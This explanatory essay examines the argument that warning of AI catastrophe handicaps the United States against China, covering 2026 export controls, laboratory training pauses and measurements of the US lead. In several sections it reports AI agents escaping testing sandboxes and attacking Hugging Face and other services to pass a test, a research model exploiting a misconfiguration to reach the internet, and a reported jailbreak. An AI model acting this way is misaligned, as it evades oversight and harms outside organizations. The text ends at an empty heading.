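# Does acknowledging the risk of AI catastrophe handicap the United States against China?

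## What the argument claims and who makes it

Many people in American politics and the technology industry argue that public warnings of AI catastrophe handicap the United States in its competition with China. Officials, investors and executives have made this argument in several forms since 2023, mostly against people who want safety rules for AI. Opponents of the argument answer that a country can admit it might lose control of its most advanced AI and still compete, and some say that admitting it helps the country compete. The dispute became front-page news in September 2026, when the heads of several leading American AI companies called for slower development and President Donald Trump called the fear of AI a hoax.

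### What the warnings are about

The danger at issue is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. Misuse, in which a person uses an obedient system to do harm, is a separate worry. Warnings about loss of control mostly concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time and the laboratories that build them.

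Many of the September 2026 warnings looked back to an incident in July. Experimental agents from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke out of their secure testing spaces, reached the internet and together attacked Hugging Face, a site where programmers store code, according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). They did it to pass the test they were taking, as Pringle explained in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (2026). The feared catastrophe is a much larger version of this that nobody can halt. Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, wrote on September 12 that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) gives Amodei's other main reason for alarm, which was recursive self-improvement: AI systems doing a growing share of the work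 of building their successors. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade "low", and put it at 10% at most. (Ten percent is a strange thing to call low, and critics of the laboratories soon made use of the figure.)

### Saying it, slowing down, falling behind

Much of the public quarrel runs together three things that can happen separately.

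Acknowledgment is a public statement by a government, a company or a senior official that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. It does not commit anyone to slowing down. Restraint is any action that delays or limits AI development or release for safety reasons, whether a laboratory chooses it or the law requires it. A pause, the drastic form, halts the training of more capable models. Pacing, which Amodei proposed, is a milder form in which developers continue to improve capabilities, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. The lead is how far the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones, usually measured in months.

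In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a clear example of acknowledging AI risk without accepting restraint when he described a new dialogue with Beijing on "super intelligence". The two governments would share practices for testing advanced models and tell each other about serious incidents. The dialogue addresses "shared risks" but contains no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

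Restraint can also come from people who deny the risk of catastrophe. In June 2026 the White House banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks, fearing that users could get around their cybersecurity guardrails. It had no AI safety law to use, as Garekar noted in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026), so it used export controls, which limit the sale or transfer of technology abroad. Three months later, Trump told the country that AI needed no guardrail except himself.

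The American lead can also shrink when nobody has warned of catastrophe or slowed down. Revell's *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (2026) reports that Bessent told Congress in September that Chinese firms distill American closed models, which means they train their own systems on those models' outputs. If distillation narrows the gap, keeping quiet about the risk of catastrophe will not widen it again.

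### The argument in steps

Few of the people who make the argument set it out in full. Put together from their statements, it runs like this:

1. Acknowledgment leads to restraint. Once senior people say that AI could escape control, laboratories hold back, or legislators and regulators make them.
2. Restraint costs time. American models arrive later, or improve more slowly, than they otherwise would.
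3. The lead is small enough for that time to matter.
4. China will not show matching restraint.
5. Losing the lead is worse than the risk that restraint removes.

The argument needs all of these steps to be true, so doubt about each one weakens it further. Someone who gives each of the first four an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, should give all four together a chance of about 41%. A 41% chance of handing a rival a decisive technology would still be alarming, so these doubts aren't a reason to dismiss the conclusion. But even good evidence for one step doesn't establish the others.

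The argument needs step 4 because the gap might not change if both sides slowed down. Amodei has conceded the step's importance, telling CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his own proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down too, as Qi noted in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026).

Step 5 compares the harm of falling behind with the portion of the risk that restraint would remove, which could be small even if the whole risk is large. A person who thinks extinction incomparably worse than a Chinese victory might therefore still accept step 5, on the ground that a few months' delay would barely change the odds. Anyone who thinks the risk is zero can accept it without further argument, because restraint would then remove nothing.

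Two variants of the argument omit step 1. In one, warnings turn the public against AI. People use it less, fight the data centers that run it and vote for candidates who promise to restrict it, so American development slows even though no laboratory or regulator chose caution. Sacks has cited surveys in which the Chinese are far more hopeful about AI than Americans. In the other variant, Beijing takes the warnings as a sign that Washington is irresolute, which encourages it to push or bargain harder. This could happen even if American development did not slow at all.

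### How the claim developed

Fear of losing an AI race is older than the complaint about warnings. It began in 2017, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The next year, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told senators questioning him about the Cambridge Analytica data scandal that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. His statement contained steps 2 to 4 in outline, but he was resisting privacy rules, not warnings of catastrophe.

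The investor Marc Andreessen added catastrophe to the argument in his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", which opposed AI safety regulation. Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance" while the United States and the West do not. This is step 5, stated as a ranking of dangers. A year later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz applied steps 2 and 3 to SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The firm paid for a website opposing the bill. The site's message to Californians was that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

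Vice President JD Vance introduced the argument into diplomacy in February 2025, at an international AI summit in Paris. He said the future of AI would be won by building, not by "hand-wringing about safety", and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Vance was relying on steps 1 and 2 of the argument, that talk of danger brings rules and that the rules delay building.

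David Sacks, then Trump's special adviser on AI, developed the case at more length than any other official. In August 2025 he announced that "Doomer narratives were wrong". A doomer, usually a hostile label, is someone who thinks AI may cause a catastrophe. In Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, he cited the competition among five major American companies on frontier models, which had kept any single system from pulling far ahead of the rest and which he thought was helping America win the race. This evidence is relevant to one old fear, that the first company to pull ahead would end up with all the power, but it has little bearing on whether any of the five can control what it builds.

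In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to capture its regulators and blamed it for a rush of state AI laws. He stated step 1, that warnings produce rules, more plainly than any other speaker, and claimed that this was the purpose of the warnings. By June 2026, after leaving his post as adviser, he was also arguing steps 2 and 3. He said that the United States led China by only six to nine months and could lose that lead through overregulation, as Moriarty reported in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (2026).

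### September 2026

Amodei published his call for pacing on Saturday, September 12. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and said his company would match it, and Elon Musk of xAI also agreed. Their three companies build most of the American frontier models, as Stanciuc pointed out in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026). In July, 1,134 laboratory employees had already signed a letter asking the government to create the means to pace development. The competitors themselves were now acknowledging the risk, which made the acknowledgment harder to treat as a complaint from outsiders.

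The next day, at his golf resort in Ireland, Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins". This is step 5 again, but *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he also said winning would itself help with the risks. If so, restraint that gives up the lead could leave everyone less safe. Trump accepted that "we can put guardrails". Zuckerberg in 2018 and the campaign against SB 1047 had attacked rules, whereas Trump objected to people acknowledging the risks. He said that "negative forces" were raising things that "won't happen" and "shouldn't be bringing it up".

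On Monday, September 14, Trump wrote six posts on Truth Social. He called AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a hoax and said there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, adding that "the only one that is happy about it is China". That last line fits both variants of the argument. His mention of data centers suggests that he had the public's mood in mind, and the signalling variant centers on a rival who is pleased by American doubts. He did not say how this would give China an advantage.

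Trump also raised step 4 in the same posts, saying that Xi Jinping had just declared that Beijing would not obstruct AI. Stan noted in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (2026) that Trump didn't say where Xi had declared this. One day earlier, China's minister of state security had published an article calling AI a danger to national security, though he was worried about foreign powers using it against China. Trump's post is poor evidence for or against Chinese restraint.

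Trump denies the danger outright, so he doesn't need to weigh it against anything. His allies did not deny it in the same week, which makes their versions of the argument more interesting.

House Speaker Mike Johnson said on September 13 that the country needed "some guardrails, some safety measures" so that AI "doesn't run away", which comes close to an acknowledgment by the definition above. He also said that "China will overlap us" if the government starts to regulate AI development, as Murphy reported in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (2026). On September 15 he ruled out a moratorium because "then we will lose our edge to China", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). Johnson relies on steps 2 and 3, and implicitly on step 4, but not on step 1. He had spoken of the danger himself, and while rejecting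 a moratorium he asked for independent auditors and for transparency from developers.

Bessent is the firmest on step 5. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026), and in early September he said that if China pulled away "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Yet on September 16, two days after the hoax posts, he was reported to be open to discussing "shared risks" with China (Curi and Caputo, *Scoop*, 2026). Those talks covered uncontrolled AI agents and the use of AI by terrorists or criminals for cyber or biological attacks. By October he was asking for "safe acceleration" and planning to propose that the two countries notify each other when something goes wrong with AI (Brown, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system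 with China*, 2026). He did complain that alarmism without solutions is not leadership (Stan, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, 2026). But by discussing runaway agents with his Chinese counterpart while insisting that America must win, he is behaving as if step 1 were false.

Oddly, these men also told the laboratories that they were free to slow down. Johnson said of the companies, "If they want to slow it down, they should." Bessent said that they "can slow down any time they want to", and when Brown's colleague at Axios asked him about executives who feared losing control, he answered, "Well, then they should slow down." Sacks told the laboratories to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". But if a delay of months would let China win the race, it would do so whether a chief executive or a statute caused it, so anyone who firmly held all five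 steps should have urged Amodei to keep going.

The position can be made consistent in at least two ways. One is that the lead belongs to the country, so one company slowing down barely reduces it while four others continue, whereas a law stops all five. Or the three may have been calling a bluff because they believed no laboratory would really slow down. Either way, they object to restraint that the government imposes on everyone, which is a narrower claim than the one Trump made in Ireland and easier to defend.

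### The two replies

The modest reply is that the United States can acknowledge the risk and still compete. People who give this reply reject step 1, or at least deny that the link is automatic, and they can cite Bessent's own conduct as an example. Amodei's essay is another, since it called for pacing and also demanded tighter controls on chip exports to China.

The bolder reply is that acknowledging the danger strengthens a country, because it will then guard its models better, catch failures while they are small, and be able to credibly ask its rival for mutual limits. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over AI risk, hoped in September that Chinese developers facing the same problems would agree to "mutual slowing". If that hope is realistic, it undercuts step 4. Altman answered step 5 by saying that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

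### Who gains from which story

Nearly everyone in this dispute has something to gain from being believed.

Companies have profited from the race with China. The data company Scale AI and the software company Palantir both pressed the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won contracts, worth $249 million for Scale in 2022 and up to $10 billion for Palantir. Transformer noted that Sacks has invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, calls the risks of AI overblown, and a slowdown would hurt his company's chip sales. Nvidia also calls export controls "misguided", so its interest lies in selling to both countries. For Trump the stakes are political. Data centers had become an issue in the November midterm elections, and Basu argued in *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026) that Trump sees the AI boom as his own and the safety revolt as an attempt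 to deny him his place in history. His opponents also had elections in mind, and Barack Obama had just urged Democrats to campaign on AI safety.

AI laboratories have invoked both the race with China and the danger of AI. Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people in all areas) and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times. Greg Brockman of OpenAI joined Andreessen Horowitz in launching a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". About a year later, Altman endorsed a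 slowdown. Amodei had warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first.

Critics also say the warnings are self-interested. Sacks says the laboratories want regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect established companies from newer rivals. He also says they fear product-liability suits if their models enable a damaging cyberattack. Bessent accused them of predicting a 10% chance of destroying the world and then asking for a "liability shield". Amodei did ask for an exemption from antitrust law so that competitors could coordinate on safety, and such an exemption can also protect a cartel. Sacks has gone further on the podcast he co-hosts, describing a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials.

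Funders support the warnings about AI catastrophe, but not everyone they fund opposes the race with China. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes and now called Coefficient Giving, paid for some of the think-tank work behind the Biden administration's chip controls, which were meant to keep China behind. It once gave OpenAI $30 million, has close links with Anthropic, and is the main funder of Transformer, whose history of the race story is skeptical of nearly everyone in it. Chinese commentators told Qi that both American camps wanted to contain China.

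The accusations are hard to reconcile. Trump asked on September 14 when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks thinks the same leaders want regulation because it would entrench them. Rules strict enough to bankrupt Anthropic and OpenAI would do little to protect them from competitors. If Trump is right about the cost, the executives asking for such rules are either badly mistaken about their own business or more frightened than he believes.

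## How warnings of catastrophe could slow American labs

A warning slows American laboratories only if somebody acts on it. The federal government can order a laboratory to hold back, the laboratory's managers can choose to, or a state legislature can pass a law that forces it to. Even then, the warning is to blame only if it was a real cause of the action and the action delays work that matters in the race with China. The months from June to December 2026 are a fairly good test of both conditions, because the government, OpenAI and Anthropic all held something back.

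### The June withdrawal

A warning can slow American labs through federal action only if officials take it seriously, find a legal power that covers AI models, and use that power to restrict development as well as sales. The lack of such a power seemed to be the main obstacle until June 2026, when the Commerce Department turned to export controls.

On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a license before letting any foreign person use its Mythos and Fable models. No earlier export control had covered access to an AI model, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement applied even to citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) explained that Anthropic had launched the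 models only days before and had no easy way to sort its users by nationality. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for every customer. The department later restored access for some trusted partners. It ended the controls on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026), and the models returned on July 1, after 19 days. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

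In the Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America* (2026), Jon Decker, who runs the advocacy group American Commitment, blamed Anthropic for the government's controls on AI models. By his account, the administration started with light rules but eventually gave Anthropic the intervention it had been begging for. It first imposed controls on Anthropic, then did the same to OpenAI when GPT-5.6 was ready. (Decker calls the limits on GPT-5.6 export controls as well.) He worries about a "bifurcated AI" market in which a few favored corporations get the best models and everyone else goes without. He also points out that Anthropic had lobbied for months for export controls on Nvidia's chips before it became subject to export controls itself.

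Decker's best evidence is a Trump administration official's remark to Politico: "You can't tell everyone that your product might destroy the world" and then expect the government to stay out of it. The remark comes from one unnamed official, speaking after the government imposed the restraint. Still, it is unusually direct evidence for step 1 of the argument, because someone inside that government was connecting the restraint to the warnings.

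The timing also supports Decker's argument, more than he noticed. By June 10, Amodei had asked in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for the government to have the power to block or reverse the release of models that fail safety tests, and two days later the government blocked two of his company's models.

### What the government was afraid of

The government had not disclosed the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) appeared, so this account of its reasons relies on what Anthropic and Lutnick said about it. Anthropic said the order cited "national security authorities". The Standing's *Commerce Department forces Anthropic to disable two AI models* (2026) reports that the government believed somebody had found a way to jailbreak Fable 5, or get it to ignore its safeguards, though Lutnick's letter contained no details. When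 Lutnick withdrew the controls, he mentioned an evaluation of "diversion risks" in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export law, diversion means that goods end up with a user or country the seller had no permission to supply.

In both of these, the fear is that a person, probably a foreigner, will get hold of an obedient model and do harm with it, not that humans will lose control of the model. An official who had never heard of AI takeover could have signed that letter. The export control order left Americans free to use the model, so it makes much more sense as a way to keep a powerful tool from rivals than as a remedy for a product that might destroy the world.

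The government also had good reason to care who could use Anthropic's newer models, because an earlier one, Claude Mythos Preview, had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape", as Amodei put it in the same essay. The next controls fell on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, as would be expected if the government was responding to capabilities and restricting whichever laboratory produced the next very strong model. If talk of catastrophe had brought on the controls, they should have fallen on the company that talked about it most, and Sacks had been accusing Anthropic of fear-mongering since October 2025. Decker can reply that Anthropic's warnings created a habit of imposing controls, which then affected OpenAI too, and two cases are too few to rule that out. But he also calls the decision to halt Anthropic's models "inexplicable", which is odd because his column offers an explanation for it.

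Talk of catastrophe probably made officials quicker to act, and it left Anthropic in a weak position to complain. But they acted in response to a model that could hack and a report of a hole in its safeguards, and they would quite likely have issued a similar order even if nobody at Anthropic had ever warned of catastrophe. Anthropic could have avoided drawing attention to the hacking only by keeping quiet about what its product could do, which would have been a much bigger change than softening its tone.

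Another problem for Decker is that the order did so much damage partly because the government had no law made for the purpose. It used a tool that was designed for shipping goods abroad and worked by nationality, so everybody lost access to two models because of a worry about one model's safeguards. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) carried a statement in which Anthropic responded that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". Anthropic might well have lost fewer than 19 days under a law with stated grounds and a narrower remedy, though Congress might not write a good one.

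### Late releases and late research

The June order kept customers from using two finished models but did not stop Anthropic from working on the next ones. The company lost sales and whatever it would have learned from its users, and American businesses lost the use of the models. The order may also have slowed research, because it applied to Anthropic's foreign staff, and researchers work more slowly without the company's best model. That would be the strongest reason to count the order as a loss of research time, but the ban lasted less than three weeks.

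Withdrawing a model also stops Chinese firms from copying it through distillation, as happened while Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were switched off. A delayed release can therefore slow Chinese firms a little as well as the American lab, whereas delayed research slows only the lab doing it. This distinction is often missing from arguments about lost time.

### When laboratories stop themselves

Voluntary restraint needs managers who believe the warning and will accept the disadvantage while their competitors carry on. They also have to stop something that the next model depends on, which is hard to do. Anthropic, the laboratory best known for its warnings, once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to control them, but it rolled that promise back in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Four months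 later, the government imposed a restraint on the company.

In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI also put its largest planned run of this kind on hold indefinitely, and kept many other jobs frozen until engineers had moved them into better-isolated systems. Monitoring the models now takes extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored work uses. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", so research itself was delayed this time, unlike in June.

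OpenAI said it paused training because of the July attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, had dangerous hacking skills. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the same agents had also attacked four other services. A company whose software has just broken into five other organizations has ordinary reasons to pause and investigate, whatever it thinks about the risk of extinction.

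Yet acknowledging the risk did play a part. OpenAI had committed in an internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, to pausing development if a model reached a "Critical" level of risk. When a test showed that Astra had reached that level for cybersecurity, the company followed the policy. Its earlier admission that a model could become too dangerous to keep developing as usual thus led to restraint, based on a capability it had measured. The delay was short. OpenAI was already rolling out the model, by then called GPT-6 Astra, when Fortune (2026) wrote about it on September 8, a month after the company had announced the slowdown.

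OpenAI announced a second halt to training on September 25. An internal research model had exploited a misconfiguration to get limited access to the internet, according to a Reuters report on KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Four days after the announcement, with training still paused, OpenAI released a new model, according to the French site Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026). In June, by contrast, customers had waited while research continued. Training resumed on October 1, after 11 days by Radar Digital's count in *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

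Anthropic's delay in November comes closest to what step 1 describes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text and other data. Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment, meaning that its models behave as intended, and better security for its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Nobody had ordered the delay. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted it, in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Johnson (2026) noted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei could extend the delay if he is not satisfied by January.

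Some readers doubted that Anthropic was giving up much. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining a batch of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an insider would expose a fake pause. The part of the work that guards against theft of model weights also protects the American lead, because a thief, whether working for Beijing or anyone else, gets the model without having to train it.

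### Six weeks or three days

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown, used its model of AI progress to estimate a median delay of only two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, according to *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026).

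Both figures can be right, because Amodei was counting how much later one training run starts, while Lifland was counting how much later AI in general becomes dangerous. Most of what determines when AI becomes dangerous continues during the six weeks, as researchers run experiments and improve their methods with the help of existing models. When pretraining begins in January, it can use what they learned in November and December, so the new model will come later but should be somewhat better than the one Anthropic would have started in November.

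Anthropic mainly loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks. Suppose the new model would have made them 6% faster than the old one does. Working without it for 42 days would then set them back about two and a half days. The 6% only illustrates how a delay of weeks can set research back by days, and the group's own calculation is far more elaborate. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly low.

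Anthropic's other measure is shorter but has a larger effect. For the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. This directly slows recursive self-improvement, and it recurs with every generation, whereas the pretraining delay happens once. Lifland's figures assume that Anthropic keeps the rule throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, but Anthropic has so far called it an experiment. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The delay was more than 14 days because the waits add up, but not hugely more, since research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

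For comparison, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the delay if companies could spend only 15% of their computing power on making AI more capable. That limit would restrict the research itself, and the estimated delay is much longer.

| Measure | Modeled delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week wait before one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
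| 14-day wait before using each new model for capabilities research | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research and 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland); 37 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| The same wait at 60 days | 126 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year to the "intelligence explosion" (Larsen and Dean) |

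These numbers are uncertain because they come from one group's forecasts and one family of models, with wide ranges around the medians. People who want a long pause also have a reason to describe Anthropic's steps as trivial, and Amodei has a reason to describe them as a sacrifice. Whatever the exact figures, a company can announce a delay of weeks and lose only days of research if it stops one activity and continues the others.

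For someone worried about China, which count matters depends on what the race is for. Anthropic's next model could be up to six weeks late, which matters if the goal is to have the best model on sale, though OpenAI and Google would still be selling theirs. If the goal is to reach some decisive capability first, Anthropic has given up days. Häggström (2026), who fears catastrophe rather than China, writes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he was close to speechless at how small the 14-day offer was. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50, but after reading the details he decided he should have written 85 instead of 50.

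### Sacks's 1,200 state laws

Fear of catastrophe can slow a frontier laboratory if it leads state legislators to pass a law and complying with that law takes time away from building models. At Davos in January 2026, Sacks said he worried that America could lose the AI race "if we have 1,200 different AI laws in the states" (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*).

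His 1,200 state AI laws were hypothetical. The number is close to the count of AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025, and only around one in ten of those became law. Most of the ones that passed deal with things like deepfakes, chatbots and how state agencies use AI. A legislator can want to ban faked nude pictures, for example, without believing that AI could cause human extinction.

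Far fewer laws are aimed at frontier developers. Amodei's June essay names three that Anthropic supported: SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois, which passed only in 2026. There could be others, but three would be 0.25% of Sacks's 1,200. Sacks's account of the cause is a good one for these laws. SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" to include a model that evades its developer's control, and Anthropic, which had warned of catastrophe, helped to get all three laws passed.

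But these laws are weak evidence that warnings have slowed American labs. Amodei describes them as transparency legislation, which requires developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. Compliance takes staff and lawyers, but labs do not have to wait before they train or release a model. SB 1047, the California bill that might have made them wait, never became law.

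Sacks could answer that fifty sets of rules are expensive even when each one is mild, particularly for a startup with no compliance department. That is a reasonable complaint about state AI law in general, but warnings of catastrophe explain very few of those rules. Washington can also weaken state AI rules, as Trump tried to do with a December 2025 executive order. Sacks's side has a stronger reason to worry about future laws. Amodei now thinks transparency is no longer enough and wants binding tests that can block a release. If a few large states required such tests, state law could begin to delay American labs significantly.

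### After the September warnings

If warnings lead to restraint, the laboratory chiefs' calls for a slowdown in September 2026 should have led to a lot of it.

Trump did not slow the labs. Late in the month, after agreeing with Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers, he told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The White House did endorse outside evaluators inside the labs, a form of inspection that takes little time.

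The companies did somewhat more. OpenAI's second halt came less than two weeks after Altman promised to match Anthropic's pace, but the company tied it to a security failure and resumed training once it had new safeguards. It also expected to "hit pause" again as other problems emerged. Anthropic's six weeks and its 14-day wait are therefore the clearest restraint to follow from the September warnings. In the essay announcing those measures, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable".

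The federal government forced a laboratory to withdraw its models in June, when the warnings were quieter, but refused to slow anyone down after the warnings had become much louder. That is hard to explain if warnings drive its decisions. Security incidents and test results explain the record better: a suspected jailbreak in June, a hacking spree and a "Critical" rating in the summer, and a leak in the isolation of a research model in September. Warnings may still have influenced how people interpreted those events. A manager who already believes that AI could escape control will see a rogue agent as a sign of worse to come, while another manager might treat it as a bug.

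Less than three months is also a short time in which to judge Congress, which could still pass a law that delays the laboratories by months. The September warnings would then be only partly responsible. Lawmakers were already stepping up efforts on an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, and by then models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all been involved in security incidents.

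## How large the American lead is and what moves it

Some people who follow the race closely say America leads China by three months, and others say nine. A six-week stop would use up almost half of a three-month lead but only about 15% of a nine-month one. Step 3 of the argument, that the lead is small enough for lost time to matter, therefore depends on who measured the lead and what they measured.

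### Three months or nine

In June 2026, Sacks estimated the American lead at six to nine months, as Moriarty reported. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, used the same range in November in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Both men were judging the race as a whole.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used test scores to calculate a gap of about three months. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight. For each open model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as well. On December 3 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4. It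 grows by a day each day until the next Chinese release reduces it, so measuring on release day gives a smaller number.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 the group found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. The gap is wider in hacking. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier.

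The measured gap also depends on the choice of benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones. A model's training data may have included the public questions or similar ones, which would make the model look stronger than it is.

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, and Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. OpenAI's Astra already had a "Critical" rating for hacking about a month before customers could use it. Chinese companies may have private models too, so the true gap could be smaller or larger than the public one. American laboratories seem likely to hold back more, which would make the true lead longer, but this is hard to check.

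Caution about releases can make the United States look slower than it is. If Anthropic finishes a model and keeps it from the public for six weeks, its measured lead over Moonshot can shrink by up to six weeks, even though Anthropic has the same model.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced an earlier model, Kimi K3, on July 16, 2026. By the next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said the model had "reset the AI race overnight". In blind tests run by the evaluator Arena, Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, or building the parts of a website that users see. In Arena's broader ranking for text, Kimi K3 ranked above Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's flagship until June, and cost 40% less.

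Sacks called the result "concerning". He wrote that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centers and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release, and that "this is how you lose the AI race". Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* also quoted his warning against "bureaucratic controls fueled by hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture". These remarks cover the first three steps of the argument.

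Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, accepted in *An open letter to David Sacks* that China was closing the gap but denied that too much regulation was the reason. He thought the United States should at least consider working with China instead of starting a new cold war.

The dates support Marcus. Kimi K3 came out 34 days after the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic, and Moonshot must have started work on a model of 2.8 trillion parameters well before that. Federal approval of releases was still a proposal. The gap had also begun to narrow earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two Chinese models of 2026 performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. It had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, when Washington was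 not holding back any American model. Kimi K3 is therefore not evidence that slow approvals and blocked data centers have already ended the American lead. Years of them could well do so, however, and Sacks has a stronger case if he was making a forecast.

Kimi K3 had not erased the lead either. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that the model beat Fable 5 on only 12 of 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published. By Raschka's method, it was 95 days behind.

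### What the government's testers found

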